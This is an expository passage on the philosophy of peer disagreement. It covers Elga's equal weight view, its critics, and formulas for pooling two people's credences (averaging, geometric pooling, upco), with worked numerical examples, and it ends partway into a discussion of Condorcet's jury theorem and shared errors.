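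Elga also considers a worry about self-trust. If 99 peers have judged a question independently, your own careful assessment seems to count for only a hundredth of the total, so you might as well have polled others instead of thinking it through. He accepts this, because if 99 people as good at arithmetic as you all got the same answer and you got a different one, you should be extremely confident in theirs. But he denies that giving peers' views equal weight leads to spinelessness.

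### Why Ann doesn't count Beth as a peer

Elga answers that you rarely count your opponents in these disputes as peers, in his sense of the word. In his example, Ann and Beth are friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum. If they disagreed about 5,243,324 × 922, Ann could judge Beth's skill at multiplication from Beth's training and record, without any view about the product. Abortion is different because they have already discussed whether human beings have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and whether rights are central to ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these questions. So even if Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion itself, she expects Beth to be the one who is mistaken when they disagree about it.

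Suppose Ann's own reasoning makes her 80% confident that abortion is permissible. Given Beth's other opinions, Ann expects her to be right about such questions only 40% of the time. When Beth says that abortion is wrong, Ann should multiply her odds by 0.6 ÷ 0.4, which raises them from 4:1 to 6:1 and her confidence from 80% to about 86%. If Beth starts out equally sure of the opposite and thinks as poorly of Ann's judgement, she will also become about 86% confident in her own view, and the two will be further apart than before.

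The people Ann counts as peers about abortion mostly share her outlook, so they will usually agree with her. Elga still thinks that equal weight requires much more deference than most of us show. If Ann and Beth agreed about ethics and politics except on abortion and a few related questions, Ann might well regard Beth as a peer and have to give her opinion significant weight.

### Is this answer too easy?

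One complaint is that Elga's advice amounts to listening only to people who agree with you. He replies that you should always consider opposing arguments with an open mind, and that his rule concerns how far the mere fact of disagreement should move you. This reply is fair, but it allows Ann to learn nothing from the fact that thoughtful people reject her whole outlook.

Critics also object that Beth disputes Ann's opinions about souls and rights, so perhaps Ann should treat the whole cluster of questions as one large disagreement and set aside her views on all of it. Elga answers that once Ann has set aside so much, there is no fact about what she thinks of Beth's judgement on these questions. She may still know that Beth is good at mathematics, but her view of whether mathematical ability makes someone a better judge of ethics is itself part of her ethical outlook. The equal weight view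 therefore implies nothing about the cluster, so it doesn't require Ann to suspend judgement.

It doesn't entitle her to stay confident either. Christensen discusses two principles about the man in the foil hat, and only his preferred one allows her to stay confident without any neutral evidence about Beth.

Elga's answer also fits badly with his horse-race argument, in which he called it absurd to conclude from a series of unresolved disagreements that your friend is the worse judge. Suppose Ann and Beth met as students, before either had thought much about ethics, and regarded each other as peers. If they had given each other's opinions equal weight on souls, then on the infants, then on rights, their views would probably have stayed close. They could reach opposite ends of the spectrum only by repeatedly ignoring the equal-weight rule, and Elga's answer would now let them keep the opinions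 they formed by ignoring it. If they met later, neither broke the rule. But it is odd that the timing of their meeting should matter so much, especially since Elga's "prior" opinions are not supposed to depend on dates.

Fritz (2016) argues that the choice of what to set aside poses a challenge for conciliationists in general. If they define a moral dispute narrowly, they can distrust an opponent because of her other moral views, but they risk licensing dogmatism. They also make a great deal depend on the superficial question of where one dispute stops and the next begins. In the example of Ann and Beth, Ann can dismiss Beth if we call their dispute "abortion", but she may not be able to if we call it "the moral status of human beings".

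### Accepting the doubt

Some philosophers think we should accept that we know less about controversial questions than we supposed. Feldman and Warfield report in their introduction to the anthology *Disagreement* (2010) that Hilary Kornblith contrasts philosophy with mathematics and science, where consensus tends to emerge over time. Because consensus emerges much less in philosophy, he concludes that philosophical beliefs are typically unjustified when peers dispute them. One argument for his view is that if equally able experts divide evenly among five incompatible theories, at least 80% of them are wrong, however good each one's arguments seem.

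This doubt would be less crippling than the word "spineless" suggests. It wouldn't affect the many things nobody disputes, and Ann could still vote and campaign with a credence of 0.55, just as a doctor can choose a treatment without being sure it is best. Catherine Elgin distinguishes accepting a claim from believing it. She thinks we usually can't control our beliefs, but that it can be rational to keep accepting a disputed claim if doing so is valuable enough.

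Hardly anyone can maintain such general doubt. Peter van Inwagen admits that he can't give up many of his disputed beliefs, can't accept that they are irrational, and can't satisfactorily answer the arguments that they are. This doesn't refute those arguments, since people often can't believe what the evidence supports. But it does make general doubt a demanding conclusion, and conciliationists who accept it must also doubt conciliationism.

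### True but not rationally believable

Many able epistemologists reject conciliationism, and its supporters count some of them as peers. So by conciliationism's own standard, its supporters should become less confident in it.

This doesn't show that conciliationism is false. If someone skilfully frames an innocent woman, jurors may be unable to rationally believe that she is innocent, even though she is. Christensen (2013), in *Epistemic Modesty Defended*, points out that conciliationism could be in the same position. Its supporters can't rationally be confident of it while so many experts reject it, but they could be if those experts came to accept it. In 2009 he had cheerfully suggested that conciliationists keep publishing arguments until the experts agreed. By 2013 he thought he had underestimated the problem, because of a further argument that the view gives inconsistent advice.

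### From doubt to inconsistency

Christensen's *Akratic (Epistemic) Modesty* illustrates this argument with an example. Alma is a conciliationist who is 90% confident of physicalism, roughly the view that everything, including the mind, is physical. Bento, whom she regards as a peer, is confident that physicalism is false, so she lowers her credence in it to 0.5. Bento then tells her that he also rejects conciliationism, and thinks that other people's opinions on philosophical questions should not affect your own. Alma lowers her credence in conciliationism to 0.5 as well.

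She now thinks there is a 50% chance that conciliationism is correct, in which case her credence in physicalism should be 0.5, and a 50% chance that Bento's steadfast view is correct, in which case it should be 0.9. Weighting these equally, she expects the rational credence to be 0.7. If she moves to 0.7, she violates conciliationism, which requires 0.5, but she would move only because she had followed conciliationism when Bento disputed it.

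Elga (2007), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, compares this to an imagined case in which *Consumer Reports* recommends buying only toaster X, but also recommends following *Smart Shopper*, which recommends buying only toaster Y. Nobody could follow all of this advice. Elga argues that any basic method for forming beliefs is incoherent in the same way if it ever recommends a competing method over itself. Even if every philosopher accepted conciliationism, it would still give inconsistent advice for possible cases in which experts rejected it. Elga concludes that views requiring us to conciliate about everything "stand refuted".

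However, the argument relies on an unstated premise that Alma's credence in physicalism should reflect her opinion about which credence is rational. Without this premise, she could obey conciliationism without inconsistency by keeping her credence at 0.5 while doubting that this is rational. Christensen calls an assumption of this kind a "level-connection". Conciliationists can't easily reject it, since they normally say that Bento's disagreement matters because it gives Alma reason to think that her original confidence wasn't rational.

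The simplest version of the premise has peculiar results. Suppose Connie is 99% confident of conciliationism until she talks to Steadman, a peer who is equally confident of a steadfast view, and she drops to 50%. If she then averages the confidence levels that the two views recommend, weighting each by her confidence in that view, she moves up to about 75%. But now she trusts conciliationism more, so she recalculates and moves down to 62%, then up to 68%, and so on. These changes come from her own recalculation, not from Steadman repeating himself. Elga notes that once you know someone is stubborn, hearing the same opinion again tells you nothing new.

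The philosopher Matt Weiner has shown that Connie's calculations do settle down, at about two-thirds. But the more likely she thinks either view is, the more weight she gives to its recommendation, and conciliationism recommends that she doubt it, while the steadfast view recommends that she remain sure of conciliationism. This hardly seems a sensible way to decide between them. Christensen blames the averaging rule for this, not conciliationism. He thinks the inconsistency argument is more powerful, because it needs only some connection between the two levels.

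### Exempting conciliationism from itself

Elga's solution is to conciliate about nearly everything except how to respond to disagreement. Alma would revise her belief about physicalism when Bento disagreed, but not her belief in her rule. Elga defends this exception, which looks like special pleading, by arguing that every coherent basic method has to be dogmatic about its own correctness. If a reader complained that *Consumer Reports* always ranked itself first among consumer magazines, the editors could reply that they can't consistently recommend one toaster while saying that a magazine with a contrary recommendation gives better advice.

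But a bad magazine could also rank itself first. A rule that you should never listen to anyone also passes Elga's test, so passing it gives Alma no reason to be certain that her own rule is right. Christensen considers the reasoning that led her to the rule, which is ordinary philosophical reasoning of a kind that often goes wrong. Many philosophers she respects have reached other conclusions. To remain certain, she would have to think that she is unusually reliable on this topic or just lucky. If she defends herself by saying that her rule is correct, she begs the question in the way that conciliationists forbid everywhere else.

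Blessenohl (2015), in *Self-Exempting Conciliationism is Arbitrary*, adds that the usual arguments for conciliating seem to apply equally to disagreements about disagreement. If Elga still relies on them for disagreements about physicalism and the weather, he needs to explain why they fail in this case.

John Pittard tries to supply that explanation in *Resolute Conciliationism* (2015). He suggests that conciliationists want to show a peer proper deference, which they can do by moving their credence towards the peer's or by not relying on reasoning that the peer rejects. When Bento disputes physicalism, Alma can do both, because she can move towards his credence without using any premise about physicalism. When he disputes conciliationism, she can't do both. If she lowers her credence because conciliationism requires it, she relies on the claim he denies, but if she keeps her credence, she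 defers to him only in her reasoning and not in her conclusion. Pittard sees no reason to prefer one kind of deference to the other, so a concern for deference gives Alma no reason to lower her confidence in conciliationism.

This answers the charge of arbitrariness better than Elga's reply does, because it starts from something conciliationists already care about. But they have to accept that both kinds of deference matter equally, and Blessenohl doubts that their usual arguments support this. Those arguments treat a peer's disagreement as evidence that you have made a mistake. If Bento's opinion is evidence that Alma misjudged the case for conciliationism, it is still evidence even if he would disapprove of how she takes it into account.

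Blessenohl also argues that Pittard's explanation doesn't cover a peer who has some doubts about conciliationism but doesn't reject it entirely. Deferring to such a peer would require Alma to lose some confidence, and if she ever has to do that, the inconsistency returns.

### Living without an exemption

Christensen first replies that the inconsistency argument would refute far more than conciliationism. Suppose you think about a complex question for ten minutes and reach a conclusion, then learn that many people, most of them smarter than you, have thought about it long and hard and have independently and unanimously reached the opposite conclusion. A principle he calls Minimal Humility requires only that you become less confident. Almost everyone accepts this principle, but the people who disagree with you might also reject Minimal Humility itself, and the inconsistency argument would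 then apply to it too. The argument would also count against a principle requiring a doctor to doubt her diagnosis when she learns that she has taken a drug that distorts her judgement.

Most views that philosophers call steadfast, including Lackey's view and Kelly's total evidence view, are also vulnerable to the argument because they allow disagreement to reduce your confidence somewhat. So the argument gives them no advantage over conciliationism. Only someone who never gives weight to such evidence escapes the argument entirely, and that person has to say that the drugged doctor may carry on as before.

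In 2013 Christensen concluded that rationality has two genuine ideals that we can't always satisfy together. The first is to respect evidence that you have made a mistake, and the second is to keep your beliefs in line with your opinion of what the evidence supports. If Alma stays at 0.5, she falls short of the second, and if she moves to 0.7, she gives Bento's disagreement about physicalism less weight than the first requires. Whatever she does will be imperfect, but one option may still be better, just as someone who has made two incompatible promises can still have a best course of action.

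The main drawback of this position is that accepting it means giving up hope of a tidy theory of rational belief. The laws of probability, for example, require a credence of 1 in every logical truth. Yet if an expert tells you that your correct proof of a logical truth is invalid, the most rational credence in it may be lower. Christensen replies that we can still study each ideal on its own. But he offers no formula for deciding which ideal to give up when they conflict, and he acknowledges the worry that philosophers could use such conflicts to excuse any incoherence. He responds that the conflicts arise only when people assess their own thinking.

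He later decided that Alma need not violate any ideal. Another of his examples is Dara, a student whose professors have convinced him that only deductive reasoning can make a belief rational. They accept, though, that beliefs based on past experience are usually accurate. Dara therefore thinks it is irrational to expect his sandwich to nourish him, but he should still expect it to. Thinking a belief irrational is normally a reason to drop it because irrational beliefs tend to be inaccurate, but Dara has no reason to think this belief is inaccurate.

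Similarly, suppose Bento rejects conciliationism because he thinks rational people must make up their own minds. Alma can suspect that her lower credence in physicalism fails his standard and still expect it to be more accurate than her old one. Titelbaum would disagree, because he thinks it is always irrational to hold a belief you consider irrational. Dara's case is a good reason to doubt him. But many opponents of conciliationism, unlike Dara's professors, think that sticking to a correct reading of the evidence leads to the truth. Christensen answers that if a peer tells Alma that a higher credence in physicalism would be more accurate, this is just more evidence about physicalism. A full statement of conciliationism would require a single credence based on all the evidence, including this, so there would be no inconsistency.

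If he is right, the original problem remains, and conciliationists still can't be confident of their own view. Dixon, in *No Hope for Conciliationism*, argues that this problem is probably permanent and that we should therefore abandon the view. Christensen accepts that perhaps nobody can rationally be confident of it at present, but says the same of physicalism and every other theory that highly competent philosophers dispute. Fleisher suggests that you can endorse and advocate conciliationism without believing it. You also don't have to believe it to become less sure of your $43 answer at the restaurant, since Lackey's view and Kelly's later one require that too.

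## Rules for combining two people's degrees of belief

If a peer's opinion should change yours, you still need to know by how much. *Jeffrey Pooling* (Pettigrew and Weisberg, 2025) opens with an example in which you are 40% confident that a candidate will win an election, and you read a column by someone equally competent and well informed who puts the chance at 80%.

In principle, you can conditionalise on the columnist's 80% forecast. To find its likelihood ratio, you need to know how probable that forecast would be if the candidate will win, and how probable it would be if the candidate will lose.

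In *Updating on the Credences of Others* (2016), Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues accept that using Bayes' rule to update on another person's degree of belief is the right response if you have the probabilities it needs, but people rarely do. You might meet a professor from a distant university and think her as good a judge as you are, without ever having considered how likely she was to be 80% confident rather than 70%.

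The number of opinions you need also grows very quickly. Two yes-or-no questions have four possible combinations of answers. If a peer's credences come in multiples of 0.25, she can spread them over those combinations in 35 ways, so you need opinions about 140 combinations of facts and reports. With two peers and multiples of 0.1, you need more than 300,000.

### Three formulas

Philosophers and statisticians have therefore looked for shortcuts that use only the two credences. If yours is p and your peer's is q, the main candidates are:

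- Linear pooling: (p + q) ÷ 2
- Geometric pooling: √(pq) ÷ [√(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q))]
- Upco: pq ÷ [pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)]

Linear pooling takes the ordinary average of the two credences. The other two rules are easier to follow in odds. Upco multiplies your odds by your peer's, and geometric pooling takes the square root of that product. In the election example, your odds are 2 to 3 and the columnist's are 4 to 1. Their product is 8 to 3, so upco gives a credence of about 0.73. The square root is about 1.63 to 1, so geometric pooling gives 0.62. Linear pooling gives 0.6.

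| Your credence | Peer's credence | Linear | Geometric | Upco |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

All three formulas give the two opinions equal weight, in the sense that swapping the credences doesn't change the result. They also agree when two people are equally confident of opposite answers. Easwaran and colleagues suspect that philosophers came to equate equal weight with averaging because so many of their examples are of this kind. The formulas differ most when two people lean the same way, or when one of them has no opinion. Under Upco, a peer's credence of 0.5 leaves yours unchanged, whereas averaging moves yours towards 0.5.

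### What goes wrong with averaging

Jehle and Fitelson (2009), in *What Is the “Equal Weight View”?*, show that averaging conflicts with ordinary learning. Their example uses abstract claims p and q, but we can suppose that p is "Nina will come to the party" and q is "Omar will come". A pessimist and an optimist, who regard each other as peers, have these credences:

| | Pessimist | Optimist | Average |
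|---|---|---|---|
| Both come | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.325 |
| Only Nina comes | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.225 |
| Only Omar comes | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.225 |
| Neither comes | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.225 |

Suppose they average their credences and then learn that Nina is coming. Their credence that Omar will come should now be 0.325 ÷ 0.55, or 0.591. If they learn about Nina before averaging, the pessimist's credence that Omar will come is 0.10 ÷ 0.30, or 0.333, and the optimist's is 0.55 ÷ 0.80, or 0.688. The average is then only 0.510, even though they have learned the same things in both cases.

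Averaging also reverses their shared belief that Omar is less likely to come if Nina does. The pessimist was 40% confident that Omar would come, and 33% confident that he would if Nina did. The optimist's figures were 70% and 69%. After averaging, both are 55% confident that Omar will come, and 59% confident that he will if Nina does. They now think Omar is more likely to come if Nina does, although neither had any evidence for this.

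Averaging produces the same numbers as giving each person's whole set of opinions a 50% chance of being the right one, which helps explain the reversal. The optimist expected Nina much more strongly than the pessimist did, so if Nina comes, that suggests the optimist is right about guests in general, and the optimist also expects Omar. On this reading, 0.591 is a sensible answer. But if the two learn of Nina's arrival before they share their opinions, the optimist is given no extra weight for having predicted it. They could agree always to average the opinions they held before any new evidence came in, but they would then have to remember what those opinions were.

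The two people could avoid the conflict with conditionalisation by settling for degrees of belief close to the average, but Jehle and Fitelson calculate that in this example they would have to accept a margin of more than 1/16, or about 0.06, around it. In other examples the margin has to be more than 0.1. Moving equally far may not bring the two people into exact agreement, so supporters of equal weight would have to decide whether equal movement or agreement matters more.

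Wilson (2009), in *Disagreement, Equal Weight and Commutativity*, uses a similar problem against Elga. Two peers know that a coin is either fair or lands heads every time. One is 80% confident that it always lands heads, and the other is 20% confident. If they average first, both are 50% confident, and seeing the coin land heads once then raises their confidence to 66.7%. If they see the toss first, their confidence rises to 88.9% and 33.3%, which average to 61.1%. The gap between the two results grows with the peers' initial disagreement. If they had started at 99% and 1%, they would have ended at about 51% by seeing the toss first, but still at 66.7% by averaging first.

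Averaging gives no definite answer when two people learn each other's probabilities and gain new evidence at the same moment. Wilson imagines two people wondering whether they disagree about more than one thing. One says that the probability is 0.1 and the other says 0.9. Comparing these figures reveals a disagreement, which is itself evidence about the question. The result depends on whether they take account of that evidence before or after averaging, and they have no reason to prefer either order.

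Dependence on the order of the evidence is a serious problem for averaging, but less clearly one for Elga. Wilson admits that Elga's rule, as stated, only requires you to conditionalise, which gives the same result whatever the order. He argues that Elga must nevertheless have averaging in mind, because nothing else in the view specifies how peers should give each other equal weight. But Elga's definition of a peer already specifies this. Elga's rule then gives you no figure, however, unless you already have the conditional credences that a shortcut such as averaging was meant to make unnecessary.

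### When multiplying is the right thing to do

Upco gives the same result as conditionalisation if the likelihood ratio of your peer's report equals her odds. Easwaran and colleagues illustrate this with a peer who rounds her credence to the nearest tenth. If the claim is true, you think the chance that she will report 1 is 10/55, the chance that she will report 0.9 is 9/55, and so on down to 0 for a report of 0. If the claim is false, the chances are reversed. She has an 8/55 chance of reporting 0.8 if the claim is true and a 2/55 chance if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is 4, which matches her odds of 4 to 1. Only the ratios matter, so the result also holds if you think she is cautious and nearly always reports something close to 0.5, provided the ratios stay the same.

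If another person started at even odds and conditionalised correctly on evidence independent of yours, her final odds measure exactly how strong her evidence is. You can therefore multiply your own odds by hers, as you would for any other evidence.

Upco can produce a result higher than either person's credence, which Easwaran and colleagues call "synergy". In an example they borrow from Christensen, a doctor is 97% confident that a certain dose is correct, then learns that an equally qualified colleague has independently become 96% confident of this. Averaging would make the doctor slightly less confident, even though the colleague agrees. Upco raises both credences to about 0.999. The rise from 0.8 to 0.94 when two independent judges agree is also synergy.

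If you and your peer started from some common evidence, upco counts it twice. You can correct for this by dividing:

new odds = your odds × peer's odds ÷ odds that your shared evidence supports

In another of their examples, friends in Southern California are planning a day at the beach, and they all know that 80% of days there are sunny. If one of them says she is 80% confident of sun, the others learn nothing new. But suppose you and a friend have each seen a different forecast and become 90% confident. Your odds are both 9 to 1, and the climate alone supports 4 to 1, so together you should reach about 20 to 1 (9 × 9 ÷ 4), or 0.95. Uncorrected upco would give 81 to 1, or 0.99. Under the corrected formula, you should also defer to someone who knows everything you know and more. All your evidence is then shared, so your odds cancel out and you adopt theirs.

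### Shared and private information

Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, argue that the choice between geometric pooling and multiplication depends on whether people's opinions rest on shared or private information. Wilson's coin can be used to test this. These are the final credences that the coin always lands heads, when the two people start at 0.8 and 0.2:

| | Linear | Geometric | Upco |
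|---|---|---|---|
| They compare, then both see heads | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Both see heads, then they compare | 0.611 | 0.667 | 0.800 |
| Only the person at 0.8 sees heads, then they compare | 0.544 | 0.586 | 0.667 |

There is only one toss in each case, so the final credence should be the same whether one person sees it or both do. Geometric pooling is correct when both people see the toss, but gives it too little weight when only one does. Upco is correct when only one person sees the toss but counts it twice when both do, and averaging is wrong in both cases.

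Dietrich and List turn these two tests into general requirements. External Bayesianity requires the group's final opinion to be the same whether everyone learns a piece of information before pooling their opinions or the group learns it afterwards. Geometric pooling satisfies this. Individualwise Bayesianity requires the final opinion to be the same whether just one person learns the information before pooling or the whole group learns it afterwards. Dietrich and List prove that only multiplicative rules satisfy this second requirement, and upco is the simplest of them.

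Some philosophers think averaging can be justified as a fair way to represent a group's opinions, but not as a way to account for evidence. When there are more than two possibilities, weighted averages are the only rules that leave unanimous opinions unchanged and make the group's credence in each claim depend only on its members' credences in that claim. It's hard to see why a group's credence in "snow or wind" should ignore what its members think about snow and wind separately, as the second condition requires.

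Geometric pooling also helps when people disagree about an unknown chance. In an example from Pettigrew and Weisberg's *Geometric Pooling*, you and a colleague start out treating every possible bias of a coin as equally likely. You see 70 heads in 100 tosses, and your colleague sees 30 heads in a different 100. If you average your credences about the bias, you will think it is probably near 70% or near 30%. But together you have seen 100 heads in 200 tosses, which strongly suggests that it is near 50%. Geometric pooling gives you the opinion you would have after seeing 50 heads in 100 tosses. That opinion is centered on the right value but reflects only half as many tosses as the two of you have seen. If you then saw 20 heads in a row, you would be 58% confident of heads on the next toss, when you should be only 55% confident. Multiplying your credences about the bias would give the right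 answer here, because your two sets of tosses don't overlap.

Geometric pooling also gives weight to your peer's starting opinions, but Pettigrew and Weisberg point out that you might care about someone's opinion only because of the evidence behind it. If you already have all of that evidence and trust your own starting opinions more than theirs, you have no reason to pool. Whether you may trust your own more was one of the questions in the dispute over whether the same evidence can support two opinions.

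### When two people agree about the same evidence

Most philosophical examples of peer disagreement involve shared evidence, so it matters whether synergy is ever right in such cases. Dietrich and List think that if people have the same information and the same credence, the group should keep that credence. In some cases this is plainly correct. If you and a friend both know that an urn contains 80 red balls and 20 white ones, you will each be 80% confident that the next ball will be red. Your agreement gives you no reason to move to 94%.

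But Dietrich and List assume that nobody doubts how the information bears on the question, which peers often do. Easwaran and colleagues adapt Christensen's example of two meteorologists who study the same data. Each knows that the data support a credence in rain of either 0.6 or 0.4, and each is 75% confident of having worked out which. If both think it is 0.6, each has a credence in rain of 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4, or 0.55. When they find that they agree, they have more reason to think they read the data correctly. If they apply upco to their confidence in that reading, they become 90% confident that 0.6 is right, and their credence in rain rises to 0.58.

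That is a small rise, and further agreement can't add much to it. If ten meteorologists independently read the data the same way, they can be almost certain that the right figure is 0.6, but their credence in rain should still not exceed 0.6. Applying upco directly to their ten credences in rain would give 0.88.

In the restaurant case, agreement can raise your confidence much more. The bill and the agreed tip settle what everyone owes, so anyone who does the sum correctly gets the right answer. If you and your friend both get $43, and you are equally unlikely to slip, you can multiply your odds as if you had separate evidence. The two doctors might fall in between. Suppose both used the same chart, and 2% of charts record the patient's weight wrongly. Their agreement makes an error in the calculation much less likely, but not an error in the chart. They should then stop at about 0.98, not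 0.999.

Synergy is therefore sometimes right for people with the same evidence, but only when applied to something they might each have got wrong independently. If they both learned the same faulty method, even their agreement about how to read the evidence is worth less than it seems.

### Where upco fails

Upco can give different answers depending on how you divide up the possibilities, so it's easy to apply it to the wrong question. In an example from Easwaran and colleagues, you have no idea when Bob's birthday is, so you give each day a credence of 1/365. Alice tells you that it is either 8 April or 9 April, and that she is 50% confident of each. If you apply upco to the question of whether it is 8 April, Alice's 0.5 counts as no evidence and your credence stays at 1/365. If you apply it to all 365 days, your credence in 8 April correctly rises to 0.5.

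How you divide up the possibilities can also push your credence above the highest value that makes sense. Suppose you and a peer draw a coin from an urn in which every coin is either fair or biased, with a two-thirds chance of landing heads. You each have independent evidence about which kind you drew, and you are both 60% confident that it will land heads. Applying Upco to heads would raise your credence to 69%, although you know that the chance of heads is at most 67%. You should instead apply it to whether the coin is biased, because that is what your evidence is about. You were each 60% confident that it was biased, so Upco raises that credence to 69%, which makes your credence in heads about 62%.

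Upco also goes wrong when your peers have already talked to each other. Suppose you are at 0.8 and two peers are at 0.6. If they tell you their original opinions, you should move to 0.9. If they first combine their opinions with each other using upco, they will both report 0.69, and you will count each original opinion twice and reach 0.95. "Updating on the Credences of Others: Disagreement, Agreement, and Synergy" suggests giving each reported opinion half weight in this case, by taking the square root of its odds. It leaves open whether there is a simple correction for opinions that are only partly independent.

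These rules also lack a satisfactory way to give an expert extra weight. The obvious method is to square the expert's odds, as if two people had given the same opinion, but this can make you more confident than the expert. If you have no opinion and the expert is 80% confident, you would become 94% confident, which implies that the expert badly underrated their own evidence.

### The order in which you consult people

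The result of averaging can depend on the order in which you meet your peers. If you are at 0.3 and average with someone at 0.5 and then with someone at 0.8, you finish at 0.6. If you meet them in the opposite order, you finish at 0.525. You could avoid this by keeping count of how many opinions have gone into your own, but you would need a separate count for every question. Upco gives 0.63 in either order, because it multiplies odds and the order of multiplication doesn't matter.

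Pettigrew and Weisberg prove a stronger result about columnists who discuss different questions. When you change your mind about one candidate, you should also adjust your opinions about related matters, usually by Jeffrey conditionalisation. You hold fixed your credences conditional on the candidate's winning and those conditional on the candidate's losing, and recalculate everything else from them.

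In one example, you are 30% confident that two candidates will both win, 10% that only the first will, 20% that only the second will, and 40% that neither will. One columnist is 80% confident that the first candidate will win, and another is 60% confident that the second will. If you use upco and then Jeffrey conditionalisation, you end up 72% confident that the second candidate will win, whichever column you read first. If you average instead, you end up 59% confident if you read about the first candidate first, and 63% confident if you read about the second first.

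The difference arises because, under upco, reading a columnist who is 80% confident always multiplies your odds by 4, whatever they were. Averaging moves your credence halfway to the columnist's, so its effect depends on your current credence, and thus on what you have already read.

Their theorem says that upco is the only rule that always makes the order irrelevant, provided that the result depends only on the two credences and the rule meets four conditions:

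- When your peer is at 0.5, a higher credence of yours gives a higher result.
- When you are both at 0.5, you both stay there.
- The result never jumps suddenly as the credences change gradually.
- Swapping the two credences makes no difference.

These conditions are reasonable for peers with separate evidence, but Pettigrew and Weisberg don't claim that the conditions always hold. They accept that the order in which people are consulted should sometimes matter, for example when a pundit is so insulted at being consulted second that he adopts wild views.

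The theorem does not solve Wilson's problem, because it concerns the order in which you consult people, not whether they have seen the same evidence. If both columnists relied on a poll you had also read, you would count that poll too many times and reach the same wrong credence in either order.

### Choosing a rule

In *Opinion Pooling*, Elkin and Pettigrew (2025) survey this literature and hold that no one rule works for every occasion. They stress that people pool opinions for different purposes, such as revising their own beliefs, summarising experts' views for a policymaker, or deciding whether a company's board is responsible for an injury its product caused.

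Averaging has risks even when you only want to represent a group's opinion. Suppose the board is liable if its collective credence that the product would injure someone was above some threshold. Averaging the directors' credences and then updating the average on their shared evidence might give a figure above the threshold, while updating each credence before averaging might give one below it. A rule that satisfies external Bayesianity is better here because it gives the same result in either order. A policymaker may find a range more useful than an average. If one expert says 20% and another says 40%, reporting "20% to 40%" preserves information that an average of 30% would hide.

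For someone deciding what to believe, the choice depends mainly on what the two opinions rest on:

| What the opinions rest on | What to do |
|---|---|
| Separate evidence and no shared background | Use upco |
| Separate evidence and some shared background | Use upco, then divide by the odds that the background supports |
| Your peer has all your evidence and more | Adopt your peer's credence |
| The same evidence, clear in its bearing, but different starting opinions that you trust equally | Use geometric pooling |
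| The same evidence, which either of you may have misread | Apply upco to the possible readings, then work out your credence in the claim |

You often won't know how much evidence you share. Suppose you and a friend both started at even odds and are now 80% confident that a party will win. After hearing her figure, you think it equally likely that she read exactly the polls you read or only other, independent ones. The meaning of your polls is clear, so if she read the same ones, her agreement adds no evidence and you should stay at 80%. If she read independent ones, you should move to about 94%. Since you don't know which she read, your credence should be about 87%, halfway between the two. You could also ask her which polls she read.

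## Many opinions that share errors or data

Suppose a hundred people you consider peers contradict you one after another. The first should probably make you less confident, but it is less obvious how much further the tenth or the hundredth should lower your confidence.

Lackey (2010), in *What should we do when we disagree?*, argues that large numbers of peers cause trouble for both steadfast and conciliatory views. Steadfast views can't explain why many independent dissenters should eventually make you change your mind, which is the "One against Many" problem. The "Many against One" problem is that conciliatory views give one dissenter too much weight when many other peers agree with you.

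The second problem depends on how you conciliate. If you move halfway towards every dissenter and forget who agreed with you earlier, one person can undo the agreement of nine. This doesn't happen if you treat every opinion, including your own, as a separate piece of evidence. Suppose you and nine peers agree, each of you is right 70% of the time, and your errors are independent. The odds are then about 4,800 to 1 in your favour. One equally reliable dissenter cancels one supporter, which lowers the odds to about 2,100 to 1.

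On these assumptions only the margin matters, so a vote of 55 to 45 is as strong as a vote of 10 to 0. It is reasonable to be suspicious of this result. A hundred independent judges who are each right 70% of the time should divide roughly 70 to 30, so a 55 to 45 split casts doubt on their assumed reliability or independence.

### Condorcet's theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the first theorem about the reliability of majorities in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, it concerns a group choosing between two answers, one of which is correct. The theorem assumes that every member has the same chance of being right, above 50%, and that the members are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these assumptions, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and its chance of being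 right approaches 100%.

With three judges who are each right 70% of the time, all three are right 34.3% of the time (0.7³), and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time (3 × 0.7² × 0.3). The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. If each judge were right only 40% of the time, the majority would be right 35.2% of the time, and adding more judges would lower that figure further.

Even voters who don't influence one another, for example because they vote in secret, may not be independent. They may all have heard the same lying witness, learned the same faulty method or sat in the same stifling room. If one of them is wrong, it is more likely that something misled them all.

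The theorem requires jurors to err independently and to be right more often than wrong, and meeting the first condition can mean failing the second. If you look separately at each kind of case, such as trials with honest witnesses and trials with convincing liars, the jurors' errors might well be independent within each kind. But in the trials with convincing liars, most jurors may be wrong more often than right. The encyclopedia calls this the fundamental tension between independence and competence.

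For example, suppose that 80% of cases are straightforward, and each judge gets these right 80% of the time. The other 20% are misleading, and each judge gets these right only 30% of the time. Overall, each judge is still right 70% of the time, but the majority does much less well than Condorcet's theorem would suggest:

| Number of judges | Majority right if errors are independent | Majority right if 20% of cases are misleading |
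|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 76.0% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 80.6% |
| 101 | over 99.99% | 80.0% |

The majority is right most often, 80.7% of the time, when there are 13 judges. Larger groups do slightly worse because they are almost certain to get the misleading cases wrong. According to the encyclopedia, huge groups are not infallible, but the claim that larger groups are more reliable is more defensible. It suggests assuming only that judges have, say, a 55% chance of being right at least as often as they have a 45% chance, and likewise for every other pair of chances that add up to 100%. The example breaks this condition because judges sometimes have a 30% chance of being right but never a 70% chance.

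When judges share errors, a clear majority for an answer can even be evidence against that answer. If you had no opinion beforehand and 101 of these judges vote 81 to 20, you should be 98% confident that the majority is right. If they vote 71 to 30, you should be only 21% confident, because they tend to split that way when a case has misled them.

### How many independent opinions is a crowd worth?

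For numerical estimates, a simple formula measures how much accuracy is lost when people share errors. Suppose *n* people estimate the height of a tower. Their errors are equally large on average, with no known tendency to be too high or too low, and the correlation between any two people's errors is *r*. If *r* is 0, knowing one person's error doesn't help you predict another's. If *r* is 1, everyone makes the same error.

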